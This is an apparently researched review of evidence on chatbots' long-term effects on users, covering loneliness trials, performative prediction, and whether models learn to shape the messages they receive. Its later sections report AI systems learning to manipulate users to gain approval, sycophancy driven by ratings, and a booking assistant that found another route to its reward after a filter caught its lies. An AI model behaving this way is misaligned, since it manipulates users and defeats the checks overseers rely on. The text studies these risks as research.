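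Technology companies have long experience with this problem, because they run thousands of short experiments and care about results months later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The experts largely agreed that early and late effects rarely have opposite signs. In 200 Netflix experiments, for example, the results after two weeks and after two months would have led to the same decision 95 per cent of the time. The experts also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the early effect on the outcome itself.

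The size of an effect is more likely to change over time than its direction. A notification badge at Pinterest raised the number of daily users by 7 per cent at first and by 2.5 per cent later. At Pandora, a music service, the effects of changing the amount of advertising could more than double between two months and one year.

The experts' exceptions matter more for chatbots. Effects were more likely to reverse when a company changed the quality of what people saw. When YouTube showed fewer "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks but up after three months. Facebook did the opposite for a random group of users, removing some of the rules that kept low-quality posts, such as clickbait, out of their feeds. After one month these users were more active, with about 0.4 per cent more posts appearing on their screens, but after two years they were less active than everyone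 else.

A flattering chatbot may be more like clickbait than a notification badge, since its replies please people at first but may be worth little to them later. This is only an analogy, and Sigerson and colleagues say only that a similar problem may exist for chatbots. Their evidence is also about how much people use a service, and a chatbot could keep its users for years while making them lonelier.

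To check a surrogate, researchers need some long experiments to compare it against. Netflix can measure how often its two-week results agreed with its two-month results. Chatbot researchers have almost no year-long trials, so they can't yet say how well loneliness after a month predicts loneliness after a year.

### Holding a feature back

Facebook discovered its reversal by keeping a random group of users on a different version for two years. A chatbot company could study stored memory in a similar way. It could withhold the feature from a random 1 per cent of its users for a year and send questionnaires to them and to a random sample of the others. Nobody would have to stop using the chatbot, and the company already has the accounts and the software.

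Only the company could run such a trial, and it would measure the effect of the memory feature, not of chatbot use as a whole. Over a year the company would probably improve the feature several times, so the result would combine the effects of all the versions. Users without the feature might also switch to a rival that offers it.

### Encouraging people to use more or less

In an encouragement design, researchers ask randomly chosen people to increase or reduce their chatbot use, and everyone is free to ignore the request. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) used this design in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, by far the largest trial of the question. They asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov,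 2026) puts the number of participants at 12,365.

The people asked to talk to an AI ended up lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with their lives than the comparison group, and they ate more dinners alone. They also rated their AI conversations as more pleasant, on average, than the comparison group did, so pleasantness ratings would have been a poor substitute for measuring loneliness.

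Unlike the four-week ChatGPT trial, this one had a comparison group with no chatbot task. Its result also fits that of Zhao and colleagues, whose participants became less lonely when they gave up AI. The dinners make response shift a less likely explanation. But expectations could have contributed to the results of both trials, and in the French trial, 28 days of dwelling on one's worries could have contributed too.

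A statistically significant effect in a trial this large may still be small. The researchers' plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), assumed that about 8,000 people would finish and calculated that the trial could detect a difference as small as 0.06 standard deviations.

That calculation concerns the effect of being asked. To estimate the effect of the conversations themselves, researchers can divide:

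effect of use = difference in outcome ÷ difference in the share of people who used it

If people asked to talk to an AI were 0.06 standard deviations lonelier than people who weren't asked, and the request raised the share having regular personal conversations by 60 percentage points, the estimated effect of those conversations would be 0.06 divided by 0.60, or 0.10 standard deviations. This estimate is valid only if the request affects loneliness solely by changing use. A daily reminder to think about one's feelings might do harm even on days when a person skips the conversation. The estimate also applies only to people who changed their habits because a researcher asked them to. Fréget and colleagues relied on participants' own counts of the days they complied. If the people asked to talk to an AI exaggerated more than the others, the estimated effect of use would be too small.

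Researchers could repeat the encouragement every month for a year, and people who felt worse could stop using AI. But the encouragement would probably become less effective while people in the comparison group started using AI on their own, leaving little difference in use between the groups.

### After the trial ends, and the longest trial so far

Following people after a trial shows whether an effect outlasts the use that caused it, but not what continued use would have done. Participants also choose for themselves whether to continue after the trial. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a trial in which students texted another student, used a chatbot or kept a journal for two weeks. Only those who had texted another student were less lonely at the end. Afterwards they were the most likely to keep up the routine, followed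 by the chatbot group and then the journal group. A survey six months later would therefore mix the lasting effects of those two weeks with the effects of the groups' different behavior since then.

Following up with participants after a trial costs less than running a longer trial. The healthcare chatbot trial ended on 3 July 2025, but its researchers could still look for effects on patients' clinic visits from October to December. The French plan, however, includes only two surveys, about 28 days apart.

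No randomised trial published in 2026 appears to cover more than three months of chatbot use. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (2026) cites a 12-week study of 50 older adults that comes close, but both of its groups used a voice assistant.

In a longer trial from 2025, Xinyuan Lu and Wan Guo randomly assigned 120 very lonely Chinese students either to use Replika or to receive ordinary psychological support, such as counselling and health education. According to Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, the Replika group was less lonely after one, three and five months.

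In this trial, the first month predicted the direction of the effect at five months. With 60 people in each group, though, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.51 standard deviations or larger. The Replika group also followed a detailed plan that included sharing their feelings, completing psychological assessments and getting help with their studies, and the students probably knew which group was supposed to improve. The French study found the opposite result, but its participants, instructions and comparison were all different, so we can't infer from this trial whether the French participants would still have been lonelier after five months.

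## Do models shape the messages they later receive?

If a chatbot changes a person, that person will probably write to it differently, and the developer may train the next version on those messages. Researchers have studied this possibility mostly with mathematics and simulations, and only a few trials with real people are relevant.

### One user, all users and the next model

A model could affect its future inputs, the messages it receives later, at three levels:

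1. Its replies change what one user writes. Ana's chatbot asks every evening how she feels, and after a month she opens her conversations with her feelings instead of a question about dinner.
2. Changes in many users alter the mix of messages from the whole user base. If a million people change as Ana did, a larger share of all messages will be about feelings.
3. The developer trains on those messages, or on the ratings that users gave. If people who have grown used to such questions reward them with a thumbs up, the next model will ask more of them.

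Within a conversation, a chatbot's replies affect what the user writes. If it asks how Ana's day went, she tells it about her day. A long-term effect has to last into later conversations. The first message of each conversation is a good place to look for one, because Ana writes it before the chatbot has said anything.

A change in what users send a model can be harmless, as when someone learns to paste in the whole error message instead of writing "it doesn't work."

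### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out the basic theory. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default.

Developers usually judge a predictive model by its average error on a fixed set of data. Perdomo and colleagues instead judge it by its average error on the data that appear once people are using it:

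performative risk of θ = average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ is the model's settings, Z is a piece of data, ℓ is the error on it, and D(θ) is the data that arise when that model is in use. Because θ appears twice, changing the model changes both its predictions and the people they are about.

Imagine an app that predicts the chance, q, that a user wants to talk about her feelings, and opens the conversation more warmly when q is high. If it never expected this, 20 per cent of conversations would be about feelings. Warmth encourages more of them:

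share of conversations about feelings = 0.2 + 0.5 × q

The developer starts with a model that predicts q = 0.2. The app's warmth raises the share to 30 per cent, so the developer retrains the model to predict 0.3. With further retraining, the share rises to 35 per cent, then 37.5 per cent, and settles at 40 per cent, since a prediction of 0.4 produces a share of 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model.

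At this point the app predicts that 40 per cent of conversations will be about feelings, and 40 per cent are. A developer who checked the logs would find nothing wrong, although half of those conversations are about feelings only because the app predicted they would be. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves a much more general result, that a predictor can shape the data even when no practical computation can tell its predictions from the true outcomes. So a model that fits its logs well may still be influencing them.

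Another prediction can have a smaller error than the stable one. If each conversation scores 1 when it is about feelings and 0 when it isn't, and the error is the squared difference between the score and the prediction, the average error is 0.24 at q = 0.4 but only 0.20 at q = 0. The error is lower at zero because a cold app leaves people more alike and therefore easier to predict. Retraining doesn't find this solution, because each round treats users' current behaviour as fixed. An app that moves to zero because this lowers its error has learned to change its users, rather than changing them by accident as it would by drifting to 40 per cent.

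Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the error function is well behaved and the data don't respond too strongly to the model. In the example, the strength of that response is 0.5. If it were 1, each round of retraining would add another 20 percentage points until every conversation was about feelings. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which methods that look for a stable model end up with the largest possible error. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of this research, warns that looking for stability may favour models that lead to less varied data, which for a chatbot could mean users who all write alike.

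The 2020 theory assumes that a model produces the same data whenever someone deploys it, which is a major limitation for studying long-term effects. If a warm chatbot has changed Ana over a year, she will write differently to a cold one than she would have before that year. The theory describes how users respond to the current model but leaves out how earlier models changed them.

### When a system learns to change its inputs

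Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, asked when a learning system will exploit its influence on its own inputs. In their terms, an incentive is present if changing the inputs would improve the system's score, and revealed if the training method could teach the system to change them. A developer may think a system is safe because the incentive is hidden, and then reveal the incentive by changing the training method.

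Researchers demonstrated this with a game in which a learner's earlier choices affect its current score. In each round, it can cooperate, which loses it half a point now and gains it one point in the next round, or defect, which does neither. The researchers set the learners to count only the current round's points, so they should have always defected, and ordinary learners did.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop of training, in which they trained a population of learners side by side and periodically replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of high-scoring ones. The learners now often cooperated, especially when the population was large. The researchers had not changed the reward that each learner received, but learners that had cooperated in the previous round scored higher when the selection took place, so their habits spread.

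A chatbot company could set up something similar without meaning to. It might train each version on ratings of single replies, then release the version that brings the most people back after a month. That choice is an outer loop, and it could favour versions that change users, even though no reply was rewarded for changing them.

The study also found that this can happen without an outer loop. One simple algorithm, which also counted only the current round, kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. It rarely changed its behaviour, so when it cooperated, it had usually cooperated in the previous round too, and it credited the extra point from that earlier choice to the current one. Ratings of a friendly chatbot could distort training in the same way. If months of friendly replies have made Ana more generous with her ratings, training may credit today's friendly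 reply with goodwill that earlier ones built up.

In a third experiment, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service. Showing an article made simulated readers more interested in similar articles, and readers who liked what they saw visited more often. With the outer loop, the system predicted clicks better, and readers' interests drifted faster and further. The mix of readers also changed faster, typically until only one type was left. Because the researchers had built drift into the simulation, their finding is only that the outer loop increased it, and this held only among systems that predicted more than 60 per cent of clicks correctly.

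The news simulation distinguishes between readers changing their interests and readers leaving, which look the same in a company's records. A chatbot can change the messages it later receives by driving people away. If the people who find it too chatty leave, a larger share of the remaining users will write about their feelings, even though no individual user has changed.

### Approval from a changed person

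Ratings cause a further problem if the system can change the person who gives them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Bob, who at first hates conspiracy theories. If a system shows him one, he rates this at −100 but becomes a believer, and from then on he rates each conspiracy theory at +100. Counting no conspiracy theories as zero, the total after n rounds is:

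−100 + 100 × (n − 1)

This is zero after two rounds, 100 after three and 2,800 after thirty. A system trained to maximise the approval Bob gives at each moment will therefore convert him whenever it has more than two rounds.

Using Bob's original preferences throughout would prevent this, but it causes problems in other cases. In another of the paper's examples, a man called Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. A therapy chatbot that always followed his initial preferences would keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences count. Each one either rewards some unwanted influence or is so cautious that it would have the system do nothing in many situations.

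This argument is about the best strategy under a given reward, and a real chatbot may never find that strategy. But it weakens user ratings, a popular kind of evidence. If users rate a chatbot more highly after a year, the replies may have improved or the users may have changed. Asking about long-term satisfaction instead of immediate approval doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because Bob is already a believer when he answers the later survey.

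### What people typed and what they said

Randomised trials can show whether a chatbot changes what a user writes, because users are assigned to a condition before they write any messages. In the four-week ChatGPT trial, Fang and colleagues used automated classifiers to compare conversations across conditions. The conversations differed in how much people revealed about themselves, what they talked about and how emotional the exchanges were, even though the revised paper reports no significant effects of the conditions on wellbeing. So a chatbot product can affect the messages it receives without measurably affecting its users' wellbeing, at least over a month.

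It is less clear that the model's replies were responsible. People who typed tended to reveal more than people who spoke, and Fang and colleagues suggest that typing feels more private. Somebody on a bus can type about her divorce but may not want to talk about it aloud. If privacy is the reason, the difference would appear even if both groups received the same replies.

Other research on typing and speaking is mixed:

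- In the experiment reported in *I Almost Fell in Love with a Machine* (2019), a computer program asked people questions designed to create closeness. They skipped more of the invasive ones when typing than when speaking, which points the other way.
- Iglesias and Packard (2023), in *Text vs. Voice*, found that people prefer to confide in an AI by text and in a human by voice, apparently because text seems the natural way for a machine to communicate.

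These results may be compatible. People may find it awkward to refuse a question aloud, and so skip fewer, but still volunteer less when they choose the topic. The measures also differ, since skipped questions can be counted directly, while a classifier estimates how much a message reveals. Speech tends to be looser and more repetitive than typing, so the same classifier may score the same confession differently.

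Comparing the trial's two voices is better, because people spoke in both conditions. Only the open-ended group can be used to test whether a chatbot's manner steers people towards certain subjects, because the researchers assigned topics to everyone else. That group had about 109 people per mode. With one score per person, a comparison of two modes could reliably detect only differences of about 0.38 standard deviations or more.

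Researchers could also compare people's opening messages in the first and fourth weeks. If people whose chatbot had the engaging voice began to open with more personal matters, and people whose chatbot had the neutral voice did not, that would be evidence that the users had changed, or at least had learned what their chatbot was good for. The chatbot's most recent reply could not explain the difference, because it came the day before.

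### Wanting more of the same

Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to more or less friendly versions of one model and kept the medium the same for everyone. Participants rated how much they intended to seek companionship from AI in future, from 0 to 100. After four weeks, people with relationship-seeking models scored 5.83 points higher than people with relationship-avoiding ones (interval 3.20 to 8.46). People assigned to emotional conversations scored 7.50 points higher than those assigned to political ones.

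In the separate study where people had only one conversation, the friendliness of the model made no significant difference to these intentions a month later (1.29 points). Repeated conversations may create the demand, but the contrast between the studies could also come from how recently people had used the chatbot. People who had 20 or so conversations answered as their month of contact ended, while those who had one answered a month after it. Adding a third group that has its single conversation just before the final survey could separate these explanations.

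People who say they will seek companionship from AI may never do so, so their stated intentions don't show what messages they will later send. The trial did give people one chance to act, by letting them choose whether to say goodbye to the chatbot. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single one. Kirk and colleagues say people were twice as likely to say goodbye, but doubling the odds doesn't double the probability. If 44 per cent said goodbye after a month, doubled odds imply that about 28 per cent did so after one conversation. As with the other comparisons between these two studies, the cause of the gap is uncertain because people were not randomly assigned to one study or the other.

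Participants also rated how comfortable they felt sharing personal information. Relationship-seeking models raised this by 2.47 points, a small difference given that the average was already 68.2 out of 100. The topic mattered more, with people assigned to emotional conversations feeling 4.15 points more comfortable than the politics group after one week and 9.26 points more after four. This is the trial's best sign of an effect on disclosure that builds over time, because assignment was random and the gap grew. But people can feel more comfortable without revealing more, and the text of the conversations would show whether they did.

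Stored memory lets old messages affect a model even if the user hasn't changed. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a chatbot with memory, and participants clearly noticed the difference. They rated its memory at 83.6 out of 100 when it had one and 33.0 when it didn't. Yet memory made no significant difference to how engaging or helpful they found the chatbot, or to their emotional and social health. It made the chatbot seem only slightly more like a friend (2.98 points). These effects may be weak partly because friendly models seem personalised even without memory. Among participants whose chatbot had no memory, the relationship-seeking versions still seemed 13.2 points more personalised.

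In their abstract, Kirk and colleagues raise the possibility of "self-reinforcing cycles of demand", in which using a friendly AI makes people want more of it. The randomised result supports the first step, that use makes people want more. For the rest, they offer what they call associative evidence. People who were sadder when conversations ended also intended to seek more AI companionship. Both answers may simply reflect how much a person liked the chatbot or how lonely they were. To demonstrate the whole cycle, researchers would have to show that the intentions led to more use and that the additional use strengthened the intentions.

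### Following people without assigning them

The year-long survey in *Living with AI Companions* comes closer to observing a cycle in ordinary life. Intensive early use was linked to later companionship and confiding (0.32 and 0.28 standard deviations), and people who initially used the chatbots mainly for companionship used them more intensively a year later. The researchers conclude that these kinds of engagement reinforce one another.

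People who confided more in chatbots at the start did not use them more intensively later (−0.03, not significant), so the survey provides no evidence that confiding leads to heavier use. The links it did find could arise simply because some people like chatbots more than others. Someone who likes them a lot may begin by chatting often and only later say in a survey that she does so for company.

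Users' own descriptions of their chatbot use also changed over the year. Of the 331 people who were still using the chatbots and answered both surveys, 173 described some form of companionship at the start and 217 did so later. But the number who described several kinds of use also rose, from 153 to 180, so some of the increase in companionship may come from fuller answers.

Conversation logs contain actual messages, which surveys do not, but logs have a problem of their own. The user adapts to the model, the model adapts to the user, and the topic affects both. In an invented log, half the conversations are about a divorce and half are about recipes. In the divorce conversations, 80 per cent of messages on each side are emotional. In the recipe conversations, 10 per cent are. Within each conversation, no message has any influence on the next. Even so:

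- after an emotional reply from the chatbot, 72 per cent of users' next messages are emotional;
- after any other reply, 23 per cent are.

Comparing conversations on the same topic would remove this gap, but real conversations have no clear boundaries between topics. A conversation about a divorce may move from the lawyer's bill to the children, and both the user's and the model's messages become more emotional when it does.

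A capable model makes it harder to tell whether replies affect a user's later messages, because it can respond to cues that the researchers' measure misses. Suppose a woman writes, "He's late again," which a classifier scores as neutral. The model responds to the "again" with sympathy, and her next message is about her marriage. In the log, a neutral message is followed by a sympathetic reply and then an emotional message, so the reply seems to have caused the change. But she may have been about to write about her marriage anyway, in which case the reply predicted her next message without affecting it. The analysis of mutual influence by Mehta and colleagues can't rule this out either.

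Researchers can separate the user's influence from the model's by fixing one side of the conversation. A scripted user, like the one Sterna and colleagues wrote, sends the same messages however the model replies. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised studies that fixed the replies instead. In these studies, 492 people exchanged personal questions and answers with a partner whose replies a human or a language model had written in advance. When the model's replies were labelled as human, people felt closer to the partner than they did with real human replies, at least in emotionally engaging conversations. The model's replies contained more self-disclosure, which seems to explain the effect.

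Because the replies were prepared before the conversation began, the partner couldn't adapt to the participant, and any difference in closeness must come from the replies and their labels. But this design also removes the feedback loop, and the study measured how close people felt at the end of a conversation, not what they wrote later. *What users choose to share*, a project at the German research institute IWM, concerns the messages more directly. It compares how much people disclose to a formal, expert-like chatbot and to a supportive, partner-like one.

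### Learned influence or side effect

Even if a trial found that a friendly chatbot makes people write more about their feelings for months afterwards, this wouldn't show that the model had learned to influence the messages it receives. The model may be friendly because people like friendly replies when they read them, and the change in later messages may be a side effect that played no part in training.

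If the later messages are only a side effect of friendly replies, a developer could reduce them by making the replies less friendly. But if training rewards those messages, a model might learn another way to elicit them, as the booking assistant in Williams and colleagues' study did when a filter detected its lies.

Existing models provide only hints. In an analysis of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. This rise is consistent with user approval making each generation friendlier, but also with companies deciding that friendly products sell. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o is more specific evidence, because the company had added users' ratings to the training reward, but it shows only that ratings can change a model. Influence on future inputs would be part of the explanation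 only if the earlier model had changed how users rate replies, and nothing OpenAI published shows that it did.

A direct test would start with one model and train it in three ways:

- Version A receives a reward only for the rating of each reply.
- Version B also receives a reward for what the same user does in later weeks, such as coming back or giving high ratings.
- Version C receives the same kind of additional reward, but from the later behaviour of a different, randomly chosen user.

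The researchers would then assign new users to the three versions at random, follow them for months, and finally move everyone to the same model for two weeks. If people who had used version B still wrote differently from the rest, the difference would be in the people, since everyone would be using the same model. The researchers would also need to count the people who quit, because version B could appear to change users when it had only caused some of them to leave.

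Version C is there because an extra reward might change a model's behaviour even if it carried no information about the model's own influence. Its design borrows from a remedy that Krueger and colleagues tested, in which learners keep changing places so that none of them benefits from changes it has made. The remedy largely worked in their simple games but failed in the simulated news service, so version C might not be a perfect control. For example, if everyone in the training group had the same friendly model and its friendliness brought most users back, even a randomly chosen user's return could reward friendliness. To avoid this, the researchers would have to take the substitute rewards from users of other versions.

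No study described so far combines the parts of this test:

| Study | What differed between conditions | Who wrote to the system | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krueger and colleagues | Training, with or without an outer loop | Simulated readers | Clicks, interests and who kept visiting |
| Williams and colleagues | Training, with different shares of users who reward harm | Simulated users | Mostly the model's own behaviour |
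| Fang and colleagues | Voice or text, and topic | Real people | Their messages over four weeks |
| Kirk and colleagues | Friendliness, set directly by the researchers | Real people | Mainly what they said they felt and intended |

Some of the four studies varied what training rewarded and others were trials with people, but none did both. Nor did any measure effects across a whole user base. To do that, researchers would have to assign different models to entire communities, because users copy prompts and habits from one another.

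Even a positive result would need interpretation, because version B might bring people back by solving their problems, so that they returned with new ones. Krueger and colleagues make a similar point about a system that warns drivers of collisions. If it works, drivers brake and its predictions turn out false, which is the desired result. Researchers would have to examine what version B had learned to do to tell whether it was helping users or manipulating them.

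The test is also ethically awkward, since it involves rewarding a model for changing people. Researchers could begin with something trivial, such as rewarding a cooking assistant for the accuracy of its answers over a month, then checking whether its users had begun to ask for easier recipes. If the model had learned to steer them that way, the result would show that this kind of learning can happen with real users. It would not show that it happens with loneliness or belief, where people may be harder to move and a developer would have more reason to notice.
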